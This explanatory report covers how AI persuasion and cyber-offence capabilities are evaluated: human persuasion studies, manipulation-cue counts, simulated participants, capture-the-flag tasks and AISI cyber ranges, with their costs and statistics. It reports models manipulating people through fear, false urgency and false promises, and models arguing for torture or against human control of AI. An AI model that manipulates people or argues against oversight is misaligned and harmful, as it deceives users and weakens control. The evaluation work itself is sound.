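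In the fourth experiment, each of 2,888 participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked with Claude Opus 4.6, talked with one of 18 canvassers, or had a conversation about a neutral topic (the control group). The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity. They increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence. The difference was 14.7 pence, with an interval of 11.3 to 18.1.

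Google DeepMind's 2024 charity study found no significant benefit from any chatbot, but it was precise enough to detect an effect this large relative to the bonus. Models have probably become better at raising donations since then, although the instructions and the amount of money also differed.

### Manipulative techniques and their effects

Akbulut and colleagues measured efficacy and propensity separately. Their nine studies covered policy, finance and health decisions in each of three countries, with 3,749 participants in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. In the policy studies, participants could sign a petition and give away part of a bonus. In the finance studies, they divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health studies, they chose between two food supplements.

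Gemini 3 Pro did best in finance, where it beat the information cards at strengthening people's beliefs, reversing them and getting people to commit money. In the policy studies, it beat the cards on both belief measures and on petitions, but not on donations. In health, the version with a covert goal but no instruction to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. The health cards were unusually effective, perhaps because they presented information as reviews from other users.

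To measure Gemini's propensity to manipulate, the researchers used a second AI model to check the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when it was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% without that instruction. However, the instruction did not significantly change how much Gemini influenced participants on any of the policy measures.

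Single cues were no better a guide to how much people changed. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with smaller changes, while maligning other groups and making people doubt their surroundings correlated with larger ones. These correlations are exploratory, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of tests. Outside policy, the instruction to manipulate did sometimes increase persuasion, strengthening more beliefs in finance and reversing more in health.

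Counting cues therefore can't replace measuring effects on people, but it still has some use. Akbulut and colleagues argue that an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning wrongs that person even if it fails. A developer who accepts this has a reason to measure a model's propensity to make such attempts for its own sake. Counting cues also costs little once the conversations exist.

### How many participants a study needs

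A study needs enough people to distinguish the difference it is designed to detect from chance variation. Suppose each of two groups has n people, and final ratings have a standard deviation of σ around the values predicted from the first ratings. Each group's average then has a variance of σ²/n, so the difference between the two averages has a variance of 2σ²/n and a standard error of √(2σ²/n).

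By convention, a difference is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a study to pass that mark 80% of the time, the true difference, d, has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in all:

d = 2.80 × √(2σ²/n), and therefore n = 15.7 × σ² / d².

If the standard deviation is 20 points, a study needs about 250 people per group to detect a difference of 5 points and about 6,300, or 25 times as many, to detect a difference of 1 point.

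Accounting for the first rating reduces σ. Suppose that final ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points and a correlation of 0.75 with the first ratings. The part that the first ratings don't predict has a standard deviation of 30 × √(1 − 0.75²), or about 20 points. Without the first rating, the study would need more than twice as many people for the same precision.

The assumed σ of 20 points can be checked against published intervals. Hackenburg and colleagues had 1,396 conversations with the slowed-down AI and at most 6,489 with the ordinary one, and the interval for the difference between them ran from 2.8 to 5.5 points. These figures imply a σ of at most about 23 points. The same calculation for donations, using the comparison between Claude and the canvassers, gives a σ of about 43% of the bonus, which is probably so large because many people give everything or nothing. Both are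 effective values, since the intervals also allow for differences between persuaders.

| Outcome | σ | People per group for a difference of 5 | For a difference of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attitude, assumed | 20 | 250 | 6,300 |
| Attitude, upper estimate from published interval | 23 | 330 | 8,300 |
| Donation, estimated from published interval | 43 | 1,160 | 29,000 |

People vary this much partly because a conversation hardly affects some of them. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked participants for a new rating after every message from the AI. Participants fell into two groups of similar size, which moved by averages of about 4 and 44 points. That split alone would produce a standard deviation of about 20 points. An average effect can therefore hide a large minority who changed their minds a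 great deal and whom a fraudster would look for.

Testing more countries, decisions and conditions also requires more participants. The manipulation studies had 10,101 people, but an average of only 374 for each combination of country, decision and condition. When a yes-or-no outcome is evenly split, the standard deviation (σ) is 50 percentage points, so comparing two groups of 374 can reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. Pooling the three countries lowers this to about 6.

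### What a study costs

Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour, or £2.80 for a 14-minute conversation. If the standard deviation is 20 points, an evaluator would pay participants about £1,400 to detect a 5-point difference between two models and about £35,000 to detect a 1-point difference. At $15 an hour, the rate in another 2026 study, each conversation would cost $3.50, and the totals would be about $1,750 and $44,000. These figures exclude the recruitment site's fee and payment for time spent on questionnaires.

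The worked example gives quite a different result at these prices. With its invented stakes, even the last participants added to the largest study were worth about $400 each, more than they cost to recruit, so the developer should keep recruiting until it runs out of people or time. It may run out of people fairly soon. Hackenburg and colleagues say they recruited the largest samples that Prolific's pool, their timetable and their budget allowed, and many participants took part more than once.

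Human persuaders cost far more than the people they persuade. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, so their 1,020 conversations in the donation study, at a median of 10 minutes, come to about £24,000 in wages. The participants they spoke to earned about £2,000. The debaters' research before the first study cost about £13,000 more, and their bonuses about £9,000. A developer needs human persuaders only if its decision depends on whether a model has overtaken human experts, and can do without them if it only wants to know whether a new model is more persuasive than the last one.

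Other costs don't appear in published pay rates:

- **Ethics review.** An Oxford University committee and a board at AISI both approved the expert comparison, and Google DeepMind has its own review committee, which independent academics chair. Yale University, by contrast, exempted the study by Chen and colleagues from full review.
- **Building the platform.** Hackenburg and colleagues needed custom software to pair people in real time, and opened it for four hours a day so that enough of them would be online together. Later teams may avoid some of this work, because several research groups have published their software.
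- **Calendar time.** The four expert experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026. Chen and colleagues had barely begun their August experiment when newer models came out, which is why they ran another in November.
- **Discarded data.** Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, collected 413 trials of a persuasion game in one experiment and kept 184. Players had left 47 games unfinished. In another 182, the person to be persuaded had started with a choice that didn't fit the preferences they were supposed to be acting out.

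Losing more than half the data roughly doubles the price of each usable trial, but the game was complicated, and ordinary before-and-after studies lose much less. Comparing two models with existing software probably costs thousands of pounds in participant payments if detecting a 5-point difference is enough to inform the decision. The published studies don't show whether such a comparison can be finished in the weeks before a release.

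### How noisy the results are

Large persuasion studies measure average effects precisely. Their estimates of AI's lead over each kind of human persuader have an interval of about 1.5 points either way on a 100-point scale. Cyber tests are often less precise. Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so its true success rate could have been anywhere from about 7% to 65%. An opinion rating is a vaguer measure than a captured flag, but averaging over a thousand people can more than make up for that.

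Small studies give less precise results. In the experiment that kept 184 trials, OpenAI's o3 model persuaded 51% of its targets when it had to find out what they knew and wanted, and human persuaders persuaded 34%. Those figures come from 43 and 44 trials, so each has a margin of error of about 15 points. The experiment can show that o3 does better than chance, but it gives little indication of how much better o3 is than people.

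Small differences are hard to detect even in large studies. After coaching, the debaters' effect rose by 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so coaching may have helped or done nothing. An interval that wide is roughly what the formula predicts for about a thousand conversations per group. The same problem arises when a developer compares two good models. On the immigration question in August 2025, 3.6 points separated the most persuasive model from the least, a difference that was barely detectable in the study by Chen and colleagues, which had nearly 13,000 participants in all.

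Recruiting more people also doesn't reduce the error caused by variation between topics. In November, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted opinion by 16.7 points on the minimum wage (standard error 1.4) and by 19.3 points on immigration (standard error 12.1). The immigration error was larger mainly because the model did much better arguing for the policy than against it. This larger error is the relevant one for predicting how the model would do with a new argument, and only testing more topics can reduce it.

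Persuasion tests are therefore noisier when studies are small or when they are used to detect small differences between models, but not as a general rule.

### From a paid chat to real persuasion

A narrow confidence interval means only that repeating the same experiment would give a similar result. It doesn't show how well a short conversation with a paid participant represents persuasion in ordinary life.

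One difference is how long the effect needs to last. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants in September 2026, and 2,782 of those in the attitude studies responded, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. In this group, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The donation participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither Claude nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

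How much this decay matters depends on the harm. A fraudster needs a victim to stay convinced only until the victim sends the money, so only the immediate effect matters. A political campaign needs the effect to last until polling day, or it has to reach people again. Nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or increase it.

The stakes are also low, because people find it easier to give away part of a £1 bonus they have just received than to give away savings. Earlier research had found that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour could be unrelated, and that conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action. The donation study therefore used a different prompt, about what each gift would achieve. An attitude study alone would be a poor test for a threat such as fraud, which depends on getting people to act.

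The participants had all agreed to a conversation and were paid for it, whereas outside a study many people would close the window long before 14 minutes were up. This suggests that experiments overstate how well AI can persuade a stranger. They may understate how well it can persuade someone who uses the same assistant every day. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants had five conversations with an AI adviser. When they learned the right answer after each one, they came to follow a reliable adviser 67% of the time and an unreliable one only 21%. Without that feedback, which many political and personal questions don't offer, an adviser that was always wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right 38%.

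Results may not carry over to other places and subjects either. Akbulut and colleagues found that participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, and that results for one kind of decision didn't predict results for the others well. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model that persuades few people about supplements will also persuade few about investments. This is a strong argument for testing a general-purpose model sold worldwide in several countries and on several subjects, even if the estimate for each is less precise. Testing this way also multiplies the work of writing materials and getting approval.

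The hardest limit on these experiments is ethical, because researchers can't let a model talk people out of their savings or into harming themselves to see whether it would succeed. Akbulut and colleagues say that causing real harm in an experiment would be indefensible, so they made up the funds, supplements and organisations that they presented to participants as real. They used software to keep participants from leaving the browser window, since they might have discovered the deception elsewhere. Afterwards, the researchers explained the deception in a video and tested whether participants had understood. Some deception of this kind is common and is one reason the studies need careful review.

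Cyber evaluators can let a model carry out a complete attack on a simulated network. The nearest equivalent for persuasion is a simulated participant, which avoids harming anyone but may not respond to persuasion as a person would. With real people, evaluators have to infer severe harm from mild substitutes, and a larger sample doesn't make that inference more reliable.

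## Persuasion tests that replace people with models

Participants account for much of the cost and delay of a persuasion study, so researchers have tried to run tests without them. Some tests count how often a model attempts to persuade someone of something harmful, whether or not the attempt would work. Others have a second model grade how persuasive a text is, or play the person being persuaded. These tests all run automatically, in minutes or hours rather than weeks, but their results are useful only if they reflect how real people respond.

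### Counting attempts

For *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), Kowal, Timm and colleagues wrote 100 statements in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and plainly harmful acts such as torture. OpenAI's GPT-4o plays a user who hardly believes the statement, and the tested model has three rounds of messages to argue for it. GPT-4o also grades whether each of the tested model's messages attempts to persuade, while a smaller model identifies refusals. A run takes about 10 minutes for a model that its developer hosts.

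Every model argued for the harmless statements. On the plainly harmful ones, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade in around 30% of cases. GPT-4o tried on 59 of 100 statements, although it refused every request for direct help with the same acts. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to remove its safeguards, it tried on at least 93% of the statements in every harmful subcategory. Developers can use such results to improve safeguards, without exposing human participants to arguments for acts such as torture.

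Three researchers checked the grader by labelling a sample of messages themselves. They left out refusals, which are easy to recognise, and balanced attempts and non-attempts as far as they could. The grader matched their majority label 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.66 overall and 0.55 on the plainly harmful statements. The choice of grader made only a modest difference, with GPT-4o's attempt rate on those statements ranging from 56% to 65% across five graders.

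The grader was much worse at judging strength. The researchers told the persuader to argue at a randomly chosen strength and asked the grader to identify it. GPT-4o's accuracy was 0.86 on the coarsest scale and 0.02 on a scale with 100 degrees, where guessing would give 0.01. These figures probably understate the grader's ability, because near misses seem to have counted as errors and the persuader may not have written at the requested strength. Still, the grader can be used to count attempts but not to measure their strength. The count also measures only propensity, which predicted efficacy poorly in Google DeepMind's manipulation studies.

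### Grading persuasive text

Graders may do better when they compare two texts than when they rate one on a scale. In a test from *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), a model rewrites 230 human-written texts to make them more persuasive. A small model trained on human choices between pairs of texts then scores each rewrite against its original, with the two texts presented in both orders.

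In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a model judge chose the same argument as the majority of human annotators 72% of the time, while pairs of annotators agreed only 56% of the time. This comparison favors the judge, because a majority's choices are less erratic than one person's. A fairer benchmark is the average share of annotators who sided with the majority, which was about 65%, still slightly below the judge's score.

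Model judges may also use different criteria from people. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), the 25 AI researchers who compared texts put more weight on emotional resonance, while the model judges put more on structured logic. A judge with that bias could underrate a model that persuades through emotion, which is a serious fault in a test for manipulation.

A reader can also judge one text more persuasive than another without changing their mind. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had a second model pick the most promising replies, but this hardly increased the effect on real people.

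### Simulated participants

In OpenAI's game MakeMeSay, a model tries to get another model to say a secret codeword without noticing. The version in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* lasts 15 rounds and uses 50 codewords, and the score is the share of games won. The result is nearly as clear-cut as capturing the flag in a cyber test, but it may depend as much on the model being persuaded as on the persuader. *A Thousand Faces* (2026) reports that one persuasion method, with the same model writing the messages, succeeded 37% of the time on the paper's own benchmark and 89% to 100% on three others.

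*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared simulated and real changes of mind using a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change it. The study used 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's view and one that had not. Eight models, given the role of the original poster, labeled each reply as having changed their view or not. The labels were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was between 0.08 and 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement.

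The models also differed in how often they accepted replies. Half of the replies had persuaded people, but the error rates imply that GLM-4.7 accepted about a third of all replies and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite about 80%. Averaging several models may not help much, because they agreed with one another considerably more than with people. People were more open to replies with new content, while the models favored replies that stayed close to the original post and gave too little weight to emotional appeals. Predicting how one stranger will react is hard for people too, so some of the disagreement between models and people may be unavoidable.

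Simulated participants do better in *Ψ-Bench* (2026), which built them from real participants' descriptions of themselves. The simulated participants' conversations with a persuader scored about the same as the real participants' conversations. But a judge model gave the scores, so the result depends on how well that model rates persuasion.

### A simulator that keeps track of beliefs

Moore and colleagues used their participants' turn-by-turn ratings to test a more elaborate simulator. For each of 27 debate statements, they built a network of related beliefs. For example, the belief that short videos reduce attention spans supports the claim that social media make people stupid. At each turn, the simulator works in three steps:

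1. A model splits the persuader's message into separate claims, and scores each for direction, relevance and its use of logic, emotion and authority.
2. A mathematical rule raises or lowers the probabilities of the beliefs that those claims concern, depending on the kinds of argument to which the simulated person is susceptible.
3. A model writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs.

The researchers compared this simulator with a plain model playing the participant and with a model that had the belief network in its instructions but no updating rule. They also tried a deliberately bad persuader that only repeated that the statement was true or false.

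| Measure | Belief network with updating | Model told about the network | Plain model | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-likeness, 0 to 100, from a judge model | 81.3 | 64.2 | 64.7 | 80.0 |
| Error in predicting a real participant's beliefs | 0.143 | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.151 |
| Gap between arguing for and against a statement | 0.077 | 0.236 | 0.154 | – |
| Extra movement when the persuader only repeats itself | −0.069 | +0.098 | +0.076 | – |
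| Rank of the repeating persuader among six | 6th | 1st | 2nd | – |

The figure for people in the second row is the error from using similar participants to predict one another. Moore and colleagues treat this row as a pilot result because the gaps are so small. The high human-likeness score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it came from GPT-5.4 and a smaller version of the same model writes the simulator's replies.

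The results for the repeating persuader give more reason to doubt ordinary simulators. In one example about internet censorship, the plain model's belief score moved by 0.3 points when GPT-5 argued with it and by 89 points when the persuader only repeated itself. An evaluator who relied on the plain model would have ranked the repeating persuader above four of five frontier models.

The belief network avoids this mistake, but nobody has shown that its ranking of the frontier models is right, because the human participants talked only to GPT-5. The method also needs a new network for every statement, which may be impractical for a large test, and it leaves out trust and other social influences.

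### Shanghai AI Laboratory's model-to-model tests

Shanghai AI Laboratory tested how well ten models could persuade other models in its 2026 risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The persuader tried to reverse another model's attitude in one task and to manipulate a vote in the other. The table shows the four models with close counterparts in the November 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues.

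| Model | Attitude shift in a model | Successful vote manipulation | Effect on people (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 | 5.21 | 92.7% | 14.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.87 | 77.4% | 18.7 |
| Grok 4 | 3.62 | 79.2% | 11.8 |
| GPT-5.2 (GPT-5 for people) | 2.69 | 65.3% | 15.6 |

OpenAI's model came last of the four in both automated tasks, while its predecessor came second with people. The rank correlation with the human results was 0 for attitudes and −0.6 for votes. Four models are far too few to show whether the automated tasks rank models as tests with people do, especially as the human results have standard errors of 3 to 5 points and the topics and some model versions differed. The rank correlation between the two automated tasks was also only moderate, at 0.47 across all ten models.

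The ranking of persuaders can also depend on which model is being persuaded. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-R1 against a small Qwen 2.5 model (3.33 to 3.26) but much lower against a larger one (2.65 to 4.13). Training the small model to resist persuasion lowered the average shift from 3.56 to 1.34 with the same persuaders.

The report also summarises the laboratory's earlier experiments with people on nine controversial topics, in which more capable models were generally more persuasive. Vote manipulation among models showed no such simple pattern. The experiments with people used older models, so they can't confirm the new scores.

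### What a substitute has to get right

A test in which one model tries to trick another into saying a codeword is useful if it ranks models in the same order as a human study would, or reliably shows when a new model has become more persuasive. It doesn't have to measure how much people would be swayed. An evaluator can therefore use the test while accepting the objection that tricking a model isn't manipulation, because manipulation succeeds only when a real person changes.

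Some evidence suggests that models can replace people in these tests. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative strength of effects across many social science experiments, including unpublished ones, often more reliably than human experts. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites two large comparisons, of 156 and 70 experiments. The correlation between simulated and human effects was about 0.85 in one and 0.5 in the other, although the models overestimated the size of the effects. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) also found that models reproduced the direction of several effects more reliably than their size.

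These studies compare messages or situations, but a developer needs to compare persuaders. The correlation also has to hold for the next model, which may be stronger than any used to establish it. Almost any test of general ability might correlate with persuasiveness across a wide range of models, but it is harder to rank the strongest models, whose effects on people differ by only a few points. A new model might also find arguments that work on people but not on simulators, or the reverse. At least one earlier finding did not hold for a newer model. Instructing models to pack conversations with facts made them more persuasive in early 2025, but the same instruction made GPT-5 much less persuasive that November.

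Models also produce false alarms. In the larger comparison that Hullman and colleagues cite, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. If one model had both rates, a significant result from it would be almost no evidence of an effect in people. Models may also have matched past results partly from memory, since published experiments can appear in their training data. Only one of 53 studies in a recent review compared models with people on new scenarios.

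Simulated participants can still make a small human study more precise. The researcher averages a large number of simulated responses, then corrects that average using the gap between real and simulated responses in a smaller human sample. With optimal weighting and unlimited simulations, this reduces the number of human participants needed by a fraction r², where r is the correlation between people's real responses and the simulated responses for the same people. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the number by 25%, while 0.18, about the best agreement in the Reddit comparison, would reduce it by 3%.

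### Screening before a human study

A developer could also run the automated test on every model and pay for a human study only when the result looks worrying. Suppose the stakes and the 10% chance of danger are the same as in the earlier worked example, and the human study is that example's sharper test (sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.95). Suppose also that the study costs $0.5 million, including delay, and that the automated test is free and clears 70% of safe models. These figures are invented too, and the calculation assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated.

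| Plan | Chance of paying for a human study | Chance of releasing a dangerous model unprotected | Expected cost ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always run the human study | 100% | 1.0% | 2.18 |
| Screen catches 80% of dangerous models; study those it flags | 35% | 2.8% | 3.40 |
| Screen catches 95% of dangerous models; study those it flags | 36.5% | 1.45% | 2.13 |
| Screen catches 80% of dangerous models; study those it clears | 65% | 0.2% | 2.52 |

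The screen that catches 80% of dangerous models saves $325,000 on human studies, but the extra dangerous models it misses cost $1.8 million. To be worth using, it would have to catch at least 94%. If the human study cost only $50,000, closer to what participants are paid in the larger published comparisons, the screen would save less and would have to catch 98%.

In the last plan, the developer adds safeguards whenever the screen flags a model and uses the human study to check the models that the screen clears. This works better with a weak screen because unnecessary safeguards do much less harm than a missed danger. It would be a poor plan if the developer responded to a flag with a long postponement.

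Screening is less risky when evaluators use it only to design the human study. Hullman and colleagues describe using simulations to find confusing instructions and choose among designs before recruiting anyone. An evaluator could try dozens of prompts on simulated participants and test the best few on people. Poorly chosen prompts could still make a model look less persuasive than it is, so the human study should also include the plain prompt.

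## Automated cyber tests

Unlike persuasion researchers, cyber evaluators can automate a test and still use a real target, at least when the target is a single machine. A realistic test is harder to build when they try to reproduce a whole organisation, including its staff and defenders.

### Capture the flag

*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes the usual set-up for a capture-the-flag task. One container (an isolated software environment that behaves like a small computer) runs a vulnerable service and holds the flag, a hidden string of characters. The model works from a second container connected to the first. When the model submits an answer, a program checks whether it matches the flag.

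The model has almost no chance of guessing the string, so a match shows that it reached information it was not supposed to reach, but not how it did so. Players in public hacking competitions publish their solutions, and a model may have seen them. AISI therefore also commissions private tasks, although public ones come with a useful record of how long human players took. A model can also benefit from changes that earlier attempts left on the target. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) saw one model use progress that a different model had already made against the same target. Evaluators need to reset the target after every attempt and read the transcripts of surprising passes.

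Scoring attempts only as pass or fail also hides near misses. Evaluators can divide a task into checkpoints, or have a second model read the transcripts and report where attempts stall. Using a model works for thousands of attempts, but evaluators must again decide how far to trust it as a grader.

AISI's suite has 95 of these self-contained tasks in four difficulty tiers, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. On the expert tier, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the time, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%.

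### Cyber ranges

A cyber range tests the parts of an attack that a single task leaves out. AISI's experts chain together machines, services and vulnerabilities so that the model needs what it found at one stage to reach the next. One such range, The Last Ones, has around 20 machines in four sections of a network, according to The Decoder. The model starts inside the network without login details and has to reach a protected database.

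Evaluators count how many of the 32 steps a model completes, so even an unfinished attempt shows how far the model got. In April 2026, AISI reported an average of 22 steps for Mythos Preview and 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

Ghanem says a good cyber range needs several operating systems, barriers between machines, false leads and monitoring tools. Containers are too simple for this, so AISI runs full virtual machines on dedicated servers. The clues also have to fit together across the whole network, which is difficult for software that assembles ranges automatically. Few people can build such ranges, and most of those who can are busy defending real networks.

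AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted route for the attacker to find. To pass, the model must take control of the research part of the network and prove it by recovering a particular secret. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

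| Model and date of report | Range | Completed | 95% interval for the true rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Newer Mythos Preview, May 2026 | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Newer Mythos Preview, May 2026 | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra, December 2026 | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74% to 100% |
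| GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the May results, and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts for Zero Energy. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.

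### What ten attempts can show

The intervals in the table use Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples. The earlier range of 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 comes from a more cautious method that guarantees at least 95% coverage.

The newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded at The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and the older version in 3 of 10. If both had the same true success rate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time, so ten attempts each are too few to show that the newer version was better.

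A developer rarely needs the exact success rate, though. It often needs to know whether the model can do the task at all, and one success shows that it can, as long as the model didn't cheat or benefit from a mistake in the set-up. Repeated failures are much weaker evidence that it can't. If the true success rate is p, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 26%. A model that failed all ten attempts could therefore still have a success rate of about 26%, and an attacker who used such a model ten times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

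Ruling out lower success rates takes many more attempts. An evaluator needs 59 straight failures to put the true rate below 5% with the same confidence, and 299 to put it below 1%. All these figures apply only to the prompts, tools and token allowance in the test.

A model can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. The first version of Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the result provided almost no evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

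### What the runs cost

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that attempts limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and that none cost as much as $60. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cyber abilities and worked with AISI on the study, allowed 1,000 steps per attempt. It paid under $1 on average for its easier tasks, up to $20 for most of the others, and nearly $100 for a few hard ones.

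At $10 per attempt, a suite of 100 tasks with 10 attempts at each would cost $10,000. If every attempt cost as much as AISI's most expensive one, the total would be close to $60,000.

With 1,000 attempts, random variation between attempts would add a margin of error of at most 3 percentage points to the suite's overall score. But the margin could be as large as 10 points when estimating how the model would do on other tasks of the same kind, because the suite has only 100 different tasks. Repeating the same tasks more times wouldn't solve this, just as more participants don't make up for too few topics in a persuasion study.

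Range attempts cost more. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of $168 and 73.1 million tokens per attempt on Zero Energy for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At those medians, the completed runs cost roughly $2,000 in total for GPT-6.2 Astra and $4,700 for GPT-6 Astra. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours, so an evaluator with enough servers could run a dozen attempts in parallel within a few days.

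The $10,000 cyber suite falls between the $1,750 and $44,000 that participants cost in the earlier examples of persuasion studies. Persuasion tests therefore aren't clearly more expensive to run, although the cyber suite will usually finish sooner.

### What a range costs to build

Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design.

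Suppose the work took five people at $15,000 a month each (both figures are invented), so that building the range cost $375,000. Suppose also that upkeep, such as installing updates and repairing faults, costs $75,000 a year. The table adds a share of these costs to the $10,000 for the suite of 100 tasks and the $2,000 for a dozen range attempts.

| Models tested in the first year | Share of building and upkeep per model | Running costs per model | Total per model |
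| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | $150,000 | $12,000 | $162,000 |
| 10 | $45,000 | $12,000 | $57,000 |
| 30 | $15,000 | $12,000 | $27,000 |

The total leaves out the cost of writing the 100 tasks, so it is probably too low. An automated test looks cheap only if the evaluator uses it on many models before it becomes too easy.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it at the first attempt, and its fastest run cost about $50. AISI can still use Zero Energy to check whether other companies' models have caught up, and plans to do so. But the test can now show which of the two Astra models is the better attacker only by comparing their time and cost.

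The software and materials for persuasion studies also take work to produce, but evaluators can use much the same study for years. The best models move people by about 10 to 20 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which leaves plenty of room to measure larger effects. Evaluators do have to pay new participants each time.

### Why an accurate answer costs more each year

Giving older models more tokens did little to help them solve more tasks, because they got stuck and lost track of what they had done. From November 2025, AISI and Irregular found that new models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual allowance. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

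AISI's success rates rise roughly with the logarithm of the allowance, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. If s₀ is the success rate with an allowance of T₀ tokens, and b is the gain from each doubling, the rate with T tokens is:

s(T) = s₀ + b × log₂(T / T₀)

In AISI's example, a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That increase in tokens is about 4.6 doublings, so b, the gain per doubling, is about 5.4 percentage points. Reaching 40% would take another 1.9 doublings, or about 180 million tokens. At $60 for 50 million tokens, an attempt that used all 180 million would cost nearly $220, and 1,000 such attempts would cost nearly $220,000.

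The formula can't hold indefinitely, since no success rate can exceed 100%. AISI also had too few attempts to estimate the curves precisely. But the choice of allowance can change a decision. In AISI's example, a developer with an action level of 20% would act after the expensive test but not after the cheap one. AISI suggests developing ways to predict the results of long attempts from shorter ones, which would save money but could miss a task that the model solves only late in a long attempt.

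AISI sets a limit of 2.5 million tokens when it tracks progress over time, including for its time horizons, because the newest models would otherwise solve nearly everything. This low limit allows a comparison between generations of models but understates what each can do. An evaluator who needs to measure both the trend and the most a model can do has to pay for two sets of runs.

Repeating an old result tends to get cheaper. The median cost of solving Zero Energy was 61% lower for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra. Testing still gets more expensive because evaluators have to keep moving to harder tasks and longer attempts.

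### Cost per success

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that a success rate on its own can make a model look harmless. An attacker who can keep trying cares more about the average cost of a success, which Irregular defines as the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Two of its tasks, from a test of one leading model, show the difference:

| Task | Success rate | Average cost per attempt | Average cost of a successful attempt | Cost per success |
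| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

The success rate was only 1.7%, but each success cost $224, which many criminals could afford. On the network task, the model succeeded more than twice as often, but each success cost over four times as much.

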